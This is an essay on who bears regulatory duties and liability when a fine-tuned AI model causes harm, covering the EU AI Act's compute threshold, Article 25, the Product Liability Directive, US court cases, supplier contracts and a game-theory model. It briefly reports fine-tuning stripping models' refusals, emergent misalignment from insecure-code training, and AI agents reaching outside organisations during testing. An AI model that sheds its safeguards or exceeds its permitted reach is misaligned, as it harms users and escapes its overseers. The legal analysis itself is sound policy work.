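When an AI product harms someone, two kinds of law matter. Regulation sets duties for companies that sell AI, and authorities enforce those duties with orders and fines. Liability law decides who has to compensate the injured person. Whether a company followed the regulations does not by itself determine whether it owes compensation.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for finished AI systems. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Usually the upstream developer is the provider of the model and the downstream developer is the provider of the product. The provider is harder to identify once the downstream developer has changed the model.

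### The one-third rule for models

The Act's preamble accepts that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission compares amounts of computation:

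compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, it instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The insecure-code experiment shows how high this threshold is. One of the models that became misaligned on unrelated subjects was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 examples. If an example averages 500 tokens, that makes 3 million tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and then using another 5.5 trillion to make the Coder version. Compute is typically proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data. The number of weights is the same in both stages, so it cancels out:

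share = 3 million ÷ 23.5 trillion ≈ 1 ÷ 7.8 million

Counting only the first 18 trillion tokens gives a share of one six-millionth. The researchers would have needed about 7.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 16 billion examples, to cross the threshold. Even if the examples were ten times as long as assumed, the share would be only one 780,000th.

The fixed threshold leads to the same result. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, so this fine-tuning took about 6 × 32.5 billion × 3 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 57,000 times as much.

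The Commission set the threshold so high because it expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to other companies that build on it. Another reason is that such a modification probably uses a lot of data, which makes the Act's copyright duties relevant. For the most advanced models, the Commission also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission adds in its published answers to common questions that most companies should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

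These reasons make sense for duties about capabilities and copyright, but compute is a poor guide to safety. Guo and colleagues undid most of a Llama model's refusals with 100 harmless examples. A wrapper uses no training compute, so it can never cross the threshold, however it changes the product.

The criterion is only indicative and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a regulator could argue that a small fine-tuning run had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But in its answers, the Commission says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold, so a company far below it has little reason to expect that argument.

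When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is unclear who counts as the modifier. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and mention control of the weights as a possibly important factor. That factor would point to the upstream developer, which holds the weights, although the customer chose the training examples.

A lower threshold would also achieve less than it seems, because a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. It has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if the model has systemic risk.

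### High-risk products and Article 25

The Act's rules for finished systems depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and assisting robotic surgery. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

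Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that prompts a general chat system to rank job applicants' CVs and return a shortlist. The company has changed no weights, but it is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool. The rule for systems can therefore apply to wrappers, unlike the one-third rule.

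The original provider is then no longer the provider of the new system, but it must help the company or person who is. The EU specified what this help involves in July 2026. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must share sufficient technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has to do none of this if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

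Article 25(4) requires a developer that supplies only a model to make a written agreement. The amended text names AI models explicitly. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer that publishes its weights could sign an agreement with every company that downloads them. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no opt-out, so a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to help a customer that builds its system into a high-risk one.

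### What counts as a substantial modification?

*Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment.

A provider can make its first assessment cover a wide range of future updates so that fewer of them count as substantial later, but the first assessment will then take more work. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether the replacement counts as substantial depends largely on whether the vendor planned for it.

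CERRE also describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own assessment, but the combination can get worse even while every system still passes. System A estimates the risk of an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest an anaesthetic dose, and System C uses it to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. System D allocates beds, partly based on System C's output. System A's vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients.

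In a hypothetical case, System C monitors patients more closely if System A estimates their risk at above 20%. The update lowers System A's estimate for one patient from 24% to 18%, which is closer to the truth. System C now waits longer before raising an alarm, but nobody has checked whether its alarm settings suit the new estimates. The patient may be less safe even though System A has improved, System C has not changed, and no system has undergone a substantial modification.

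CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on who is responsible in such cases. It also suggests periodic reviews of whether many small updates to a system add up to a substantial modification. Those reviews would help with gradual change inside one system, but the hospital's problem comes from interactions between systems. Somebody has to test the whole chain after each update, and only the hospital has all four systems. CERRE also notes that the Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

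### New dates and missing guidelines

None of the high-risk rules applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

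The delay happened partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, had appeared that month and that the others were still in development.

The Commission also promised guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification for 2026 (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). It published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on May 19 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The value-chain guidelines were still unpublished when CERRE wrote in June, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. In late November, the Commission was still collecting comments on another item on its list, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

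### Compensation in the EU

The Commission's guidelines on models do not apply to liability law, so a company that is not a provider under the one-third rule may still have to pay for harm. The main liability law is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and replaces 1985 rules written for physical goods.

Under the new Directive, software is a product, and a component can be software or a connected digital service. A foundation model inside an app is probably a component, whether the app's developer downloads the weights or uses an API. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that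 the law requires.

The maker of the finished product is liable for its defects, including those that come from a component. The component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the product defective. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. But Article 11 gives the component's maker a defence if the defect is due to the design of the product that contains the component. An upstream developer facing a claim over an interacting failure would probably rely on this defence.

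The Directive takes into account the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that it also takes into account a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. These provisions help claimants harmed by a combination of products or by a later change to one.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, it can be enough for the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

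The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of data. It doesn't cover a job applicant rejected by a biased tool or a borrower refused a loan. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so if a company builds a model released this way into a commercial product, the company is liable and the model's developer is not.

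Each member state must put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, people there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, because EU directives bind states. They would have to use the older national rules until the new law takes effect.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who must prove fault to win their claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected job applicant therefore has to rely on ordinary national law, including discrimination law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European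 Parliament now want new liability rules, partly because of incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing.

### Suppliers in American courts

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a component's supplier can be liable on two grounds. The first is that the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The second is that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The second ground suits interacting failures well because the component doesn't have to be defective on its own.

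In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued both the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app and Google, an alleged supplier of its technology. She filed the case in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the app. Character's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before leaving to start the company. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

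In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character's wrongdoing.

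At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish what Google had done. In January 2026, before a court had decided that question, Character and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The case shows that such a claim against a supplier can survive an early motion to dismiss, but it is weak evidence that the claim would succeed at trial. Google was also allegedly much more closely involved than a supplier that sells API access to thousands of customers.

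An ordinary supplier may be in a position more like DuPont's in the jaw implant litigation. Vitek made the implants with DuPont's Teflon, and they broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. Teflon had many safe uses, DuPont had not designed the implants, and it had told Vitek to rely on its own medical judgement. Similarly, an upstream developer could argue that its model is safe in most products and that it did not help design the one that failed.

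The US Supreme Court's decision in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) is more helpful to claimants. Manufacturers had delivered equipment such as pumps and turbines to the Navy without asbestos, but the equipment needed asbestos parts to work as intended. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, it has reason to know the combination will probably be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. The decision applies only to maritime law, and the comparison is weaker because a foundation model doesn't usually require fine-tuning. Still, an upstream developer that sells a fine-tuning service and knows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals would be in a fairly similar position to those manufacturers.

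A supplier can also be liable because of the work its customers give it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software screened applications for many employers. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 the court let the applicant proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. This reasoning suits a supplier that makes or recommends decisions for its customers, but it would be hard to apply to one that only supplies a model.

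California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could help define how careful an upstream developer such as OpenAI has to be, but the case involves no downstream developer who could share the blame.

### What contracts assign to the customer

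Suppliers' contracts usually place most of the risk on the customer. They do this through use policies that restrict what the customer may build, disclaimers that deny promises about quality, and indemnities that require one party to cover another's losses from legal claims. The table compares OpenAI's November 2023 business terms for API customers with Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

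| Term | OpenAI's terms | Llama 3.1 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Customer must follow OpenAI's policies | Customer must follow Meta's acceptable use policy |
| Disclaimer | Service comes "as is" | Model comes "as is" |
| Limit on the supplier's liability | Roughly the fees from the previous 12 months | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, inputs or breaches of the terms | Claims about its use or distribution of the model |
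| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims, with exceptions | None |

OpenAI's indemnity did not cover claims to the extent that they arose from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI, or from combining the service with other companies' products. The customer therefore bore those risks, even for intellectual property claims.

Suppose the clinic's developer paid OpenAI $20,000 last year and now owes an injured patient $2 million. Under terms like these, the developer could recover at most about $20,000 from OpenAI, and only if OpenAI had breached some duty to it. If the patient also sued OpenAI, the developer might have to cover OpenAI's losses too. But an indemnity protects the supplier only up to what the customer can pay, so it gives little protection against claims over a small company's product.

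These contracts bind the two companies, not the patient. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Contracts can settle in advance which company handles compliance with the AI Act, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to do so. But if a modification makes the customer a provider, a clause saying otherwise won't change that. Nor can a company simply blame its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

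### A patient, a model and 5,000 messages

Suppose the clinic's developer uses 5,000 of the clinic's old messages to fine-tune a model with public weights. The messages are accurate, but short and reassuring. Before fine-tuning, the model reliably told people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen, which can damage their kidneys. After fine-tuning, a patient who has mentioned her kidney disease asks about a sore knee, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen. She takes it for two weeks and ends up in hospital. Another model fine-tuned on the same messages still gives the warning, so this is an interacting failure.

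Under the AI Act, the fine-tuning is far too small to make the clinic's developer a provider of the model. The developer is the provider of the assistant, which could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. But the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the patient can't rely on a breach of those rules to have the assistant presumed defective, though a breach of the existing rules for medical devices might be enough.

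The Product Liability Directive gives her different prospects against each company.

| What she has to prove | Against the clinic's developer | Against the upstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The whole assistant was less safe than patients may expect | The model itself was defective |
| Likely reply | Any adviser sometimes makes mistakes, and one answer doesn't prove a defect | The model gave the warning until somebody else retrained it |
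| Causation | She took the ibuprofen because of the answer | The same, and the model's defect made the assistant defective |
| Likely reply | She would have taken it anyway | The fine-tuning made the assistant defective |

Her claim against the clinic's developer is much stronger than her claim against the upstream developer, because she doesn't have to identify which part failed. She needs the claim against the upstream developer mainly if the clinic's developer has no money or insurance. If the upstream developer released the model for free and outside any commercial activity, she has no product claim against it.

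Otherwise the hardest step is proving that the model was defective. The harm would not have happened with another model or without the fine-tuning, so both developers' choices were necessary causes, but a necessary cause isn't automatically a defect. The other model's warning suggests that this one's safeguards were unusually fragile. The upstream developer can answer that nobody is entitled to expect safeguards to survive another company's training. The claimant's best reply would be evidence that the developer knew ordinary fine-tuning removed such warnings and still advertised the model as suitable for medical fine-tuning.

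In court, the companies may also dispute whether the fine-tuning changed this particular answer. If the only evidence is the rate of harmful answers before and after, the chance that a given harmful answer was due to fine-tuning is at least

(rate after − rate before) ÷ rate after

This exceeds one half only if the rate more than doubled. American courts have sometimes applied the same reasoning to drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), an appeals court wanted evidence that a medicine had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

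The nine-language study by Hawkins and colleagues shows how much the probability that fine-tuning caused a harmful answer depends on the model. After fine-tuning on English data, the smallest Gemma model went from fulfilling 30.2% of harmful requests to 65.5%, so the probability is at least 54%. The smallest Llama model went from 34.5% to 38.4%, so the probability is at least 10%. On these figures alone, a claimant could show that fine-tuning was more likely than not to blame for a harmful answer from the Gemma model, but not for one from the Llama model.

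Replaying the patient's own conversation would be better evidence. An expert could run it 100 times on the original model and 100 times on the fine-tuned one, with the same instructions and documents. If the original gave the warning 98 times and the fine-tuned model 20 times, the effect of the fine-tuning would be hard to deny. The test requires the exact model version and a record of everything it received that day. If nobody saved the conversation, a court can't recover it by ordering the developer to hand over its records.

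## How should responsibility be divided?

Present law leaves much of the loss from an interacting failure with whoever the injured person can successfully sue, but that does not settle how responsibility should be divided. Responsibility includes testing the product, stopping it if it does harm, finding out what went wrong, and compensating the people it hurt. The best company for one of these jobs may be a poor choice for another.

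In a hypothetical case, a small company sells a legal-advice assistant to tenants. It fine-tunes a foundation model through the upstream developer's service, using 3,000 accurate answers by housing lawyers about deposits, repairs and notice periods. Most of the answers are short and open with a plain yes or no. Before fine-tuning, the model warned tenants that withholding rent over a broken boiler could get them evicted. Afterwards, it often tells them they can withhold rent and omits the warning, although no training example mentions withholding rent. Nine tenants lose their homes before anyone notices. Another foundation model fine-tuned on the same answers keeps the warning, so this is an interacting failure.

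### Duties mainly on the upstream developer

Upstream developers know how they trained their models, employ safety specialists, and can protect all their customers with one improvement. They are also few enough for a regulator to supervise closely. Williams and colleagues consider them a sensible place for regulation to start.

An upstream developer could have duties that cover its customers' changes as well as its own model. It could check who its customers are, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, monitor for misuse, and state which modifications are likely to raise risk. It could also leave a buffer in its safety case, so that the model would still be acceptably safe after someone modified it. Many upstream developers say they already do some of this, and a law would extend the practice to the rest.

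But an upstream developer can't foresee every combination of its model with other people's data. The developer in this case employs no housing lawyers and has little reason to ask about boilers. If it were liable for every customer's product, it might protect itself by banning most fine-tuning or storing customers' conversations for long periods. Williams and colleagues add that a regulator with power only over upstream developers couldn't act against a customer who made a model dangerous. An upstream developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself.

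### Duties mainly on the downstream developer

The legal-advice company chose to advise tenants, picked the training examples and made the last change before release. It also knows what good housing advice looks like. If it had direct duties, a well-meaning company would know what to do, and a regulator could intervene when a company failed to do it.

But the company may be unable to find or repair the fault. It can weaken a safeguard without meaning to, and as an API customer it can't inspect the model. A regulator would also struggle to supervise every such company. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs could drive start-ups out of the market, and other companies might ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't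 expect to be caught.

### Upstream first, with lessons from medicines and aircraft

Lawmakers could also clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new duties. This would be cheap and quick, but small developers may ignore the guidance, and an injured person may find it hard to prove carelessness without knowing how the model works.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches in stages. Governments should issue voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers now. Any regulation of upstream developers should require them to consider how customers might modify their models, and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should also monitor harm from modified models, and regulate some downstream developers if the other measures prove insufficient. In 2025, the evidence for regulating downstream developers was thin. Williams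 and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm, possibly because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

To decide which downstream developers a law should cover, they suggest three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Did the downstream developer intentionally or knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way?
3. If not, did it have other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk?

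A developer would be covered if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. It would have to register and then show either that its changes didn't raise the risk too far or that it had dealt with the risk.

The legal-advice company would probably avoid responsibility. It didn't knowingly alter a safeguard, and it had no reason to think that accurate answers about deposits would remove a warning about rent. An explicit warning from the upstream developer is one of the suggested grounds for answering yes to the third question, so for accidental failures the scheme depends heavily on upstream developers giving such warnings.

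Williams and colleagues also compare modified models with generic medicines. A company that wants to sell a generic has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original. The US regulator, for instance, asks for evidence of the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but it needs permission before making major ones. By analogy, a downstream developer might have to show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

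Modifying an aircraft is a closer comparison than making a generic drug. A company that wants to fit new wing tips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires testing how the change affects the whole aircraft. Finding interacting failures requires the same kind of testing on the whole adapted model. A generic drug is supposed to do the same thing as the original, while a company fine-tunes a model to make it behave differently.

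Both industries sort changes into minor and major, which is harder to copy. An engineer can work out how new wing tips affect an aircraft's weight and balance, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a fine-tuning dataset, and even a small one that looks harmless can do a lot of damage. Regulators would do better to sort changes by the product's use and test results than by their size.

### How a weak rule can backfire

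A rule aimed only at downstream developers can also change how upstream developers behave. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game between a regulator, a "generalist" (the upstream developer) and a "specialist" (the downstream developer). They move in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both developers.
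2. The developers agree how to split the revenue.
3. The upstream developer builds the model and pays for its safety.
4. The downstream developer adapts the model and can pay for more safety.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final safety.

Either developer can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version,

upstream profit = s × F − U²

downstream profit = (1 − s) × F − (F − U)²

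where s is the upstream developer's share of revenue, U is the safety it provides, and F is the safety of the finished product. The squares mean that each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose the developers split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn, so the finished product scores 0.5. Now the regulator requires the downstream developer to reach 0.49, which is slightly below the product's current score. The upstream developer can now spend nothing on safety, knowing that the downstream developer must reach 0.49 by itself and will still make a tiny profit.

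| Minimum safety | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream only, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | Below 0.01 |
| Downstream only, 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.5, downstream 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The table keeps the split equal throughout. When Laufer and colleagues let the developers renegotiate it under the 0.49 rule, the final safety was still 0.49, but the upstream developer took about 88% of the revenue and the downstream developer made no profit.

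A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version some weak minimum backfires however the developers split the revenue, as long as both get some. They found the same effect by computer in a version with separate scores for safety and performance.

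The model is consistent with strict rules for downstream developers, since a minimum of 1 doubles the product's safety. But it suggests that a strict rule on them alone lets the upstream developer take the profit. Rules on both achieve the same safety and leave both better off than no rules. Each developer would gain if the other invested more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Regulation makes that promise enforceable, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for it.

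The model's key assumption is that the downstream developer can add safety but never reduce it, which is false for many fine-tuned models. In an invented variation where adaptation destroys half of the safety the upstream developer provided, a weak rule can still backfire, but the largest possible loss falls from about a quarter to about a tenth because upstream safety was already contributing less.

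Under the joint rule in the last row of the table, only 0.25 of the upstream developer's 0.5 would now survive, so the downstream developer would have to add 0.75. Its profit would be 0.5 − 0.75², or about −0.06, and it would leave the market unless it got a larger share of the revenue. A regulator therefore needs to know how much upstream safety survives adaptation before it can set sensible minimums for both developers. The model also treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure, although real benchmarks often give conflicting results.

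### Somebody else's job

Rules also have to work on engineers who may think safety is another team's problem. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

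One participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines who can't stop a customer from turning the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used and believed "that the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers kept him away from its users.

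Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each team can work without knowing the details of the others. This makes large projects manageable, but it also makes it normal for teams not to know what happens elsewhere. The engineers weren't callous, and they could see the harms clearly once they stepped outside their professional role.

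The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and 27 people are too few to show how common the attitude is. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt any law that puts all the duties on one developer, because the other developer's engineers would then have legal backing for the view that safety is not their job. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise lists supply chains that cross organisations among the conditions that prevent accountability for AI.

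Widder and Nafus prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman called located accountability, in which people answer for what they can see from their own position and for their working relationships with those on either side of them. They don't have to foresee every harm. An engineer at the legal-advice company who noticed that a warning had disappeared would be expected to tell the upstream developer, and somebody there would be expected to respond.

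### Shared duties

Reed and colleagues want regulators to divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control, and its ability to prevent harm. The company that a regulator already supervises, such as a bank using an AI agent, would remain primarily responsible because it runs the service in which the AI acts, but its suppliers would also have duties.

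British financial regulation reaches suppliers in two ways. Firms that outsource their computing must ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contracts written for financial firms. Since 2025, the government has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them.

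They also want supervisors to see logs and test results while an AI system is running, and possibly to be able to suspend it. They raise mostly practical objections to their own proposals. If every country extended its rules to the same few suppliers, the rules would overlap and conflict, and foreign governments might object. Regulators may also lack the necessary expertise, much of which is inside the AI companies. Microsoft, which sells access to foundation models, funded the research.

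A more basic problem with sharing responsibility is that the four criteria can point to different companies, and the proposal includes no rule for weighing them. The legal-advice company contributed the data and controls the product, while the upstream developer probably knows more about how easily the model becomes less cautious. If both are partly responsible, each can wait for the other to act.

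Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. They distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and avoiding it in future (prevention). Each response happens only if it is feasible and the companies involved agree to it or are compelled.

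In their hypothetical case, a speech recognition model transcribes doctors' notes. An update improves it overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. A second company's model, which uses the notes to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, then starts to miss dangerous cases. That company loses customers and may not know that the speech model exists.

Market structure affects how a fault is handled. If one company owns both models, it can trace and repair the fault, but it has little incentive to admit it. If separate companies own them, the hospital can easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new one might depend on the same faulty transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues based this analysis on existing research rather than interviews or fieldwork, so it describes what could go wrong but doesn't establish how often it does.

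### Who does what for the tenants?

Sharing works better if each job has a named company to lead it. The table applies the three positions to the legal-advice assistant.

| Job | Mainly upstream | Mainly downstream | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Upstream developer tests each customer's fine-tuned model | Company tests its assistant | Upstream developer tests how well warnings survive typical fine-tuning; company tests its assistant on housing questions |
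| Stop the service | Upstream developer cuts off the model | Company withdraws the assistant | Company acts first; upstream developer cuts off the model if the company doesn't act within a day |
| Investigate | Upstream developer | Company | Both hand their records to an independent investigator |
| Compensate | Upstream developer pays | Company pays | Company pays the tenants, then recovers a share if the upstream developer hid a known weakness |

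Sharing responsibility makes the most difference in testing. The upstream developer could check once, for all its customers, whether training on short answers makes its model drop warnings. Only the downstream company would think to test the model with questions about withholding rent, but it might not look for a missing warning unless the developer had told it that warnings can disappear. A joint test plan would cover both the general effect and the company's specific questions.

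The company should act first to stop the harm because it could send every question about rent to a human adviser and keep the rest of the assistant running, whereas the upstream developer can only cut off the whole model. That option is still valuable if the company is slow to act or has gone out of business.

Neither developer should investigate alone, because each would benefit from blaming the other. An independent investigator could fine-tune a second foundation model on the same 3,000 answers and find that it keeps the warning.

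The tenants shouldn't have to wait for that result. If the company pays them first, the two developers can argue afterwards about how to divide the bill. But a small company may be unable to pay for nine evictions. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, as solicitors in England must, or make the upstream developer pay whatever the company can't. Insurance seems fairer when the upstream developer gave proper warnings, because the premium would reflect the risk of giving legal advice.

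### When anyone can download the model

Suppose that the company had downloaded a model with public weights and fine-tuned it on its own computers. The upstream developer couldn't cut off, monitor or repair the assistant, and might not know it existed. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the upstream duties they discuss are impractical for such models. They also note that a downstream developer with the weights may be better equipped than an API customer to find and reduce the risks of its own changes. Because control and some of the knowledge have shifted to the company, it should also take on the duties to stop the service and test the finished product.

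The upstream developer should face stricter duties before release, because it can't recall copies of the model afterwards. For instance, it should have to publish how ordinary fine-tuning affects the model's refusals and warnings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly suggests that policymakers focus on how developers release AI systems when allocating responsibility for harm.

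After release, the upstream developer can still publish warnings and a corrected version, but it needs a way to reach the people using the old one. EU food companies must be able to identify who supplied each product and which businesses they sold it to, so a supplier can trace a contaminated ingredient forward. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream AI developers could similarly keep records of the original model and their changes. Such records would help an investigator trace the legal-advice assistant back to its foundation model, but they wouldn't give the upstream developer a list of everyone who had downloaded the model.

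Compensation is the most contentious part. Making upstream developers pay for every harmful adaptation could end free releases by universities and small laboratories, which earn nothing from the products and can't control them. But the developer chose to make an irreversible release. A reasonable compromise would hold it liable if it knew about a serious weakness and didn't disclose it, or if it advertised the model for a use it hadn't tested. In other cases, the legal-advice company would pay.

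Websites that distribute models could also help by removing a flawed version and warning registered users who had downloaded it. A company that rented computers to the legal-advice firm could shut the assistant down. Williams and colleagues leave open whether the law should impose duties on such intermediaries. If the firm runs the model on its own machines and refuses to stop, a court or regulator would have to force it to.
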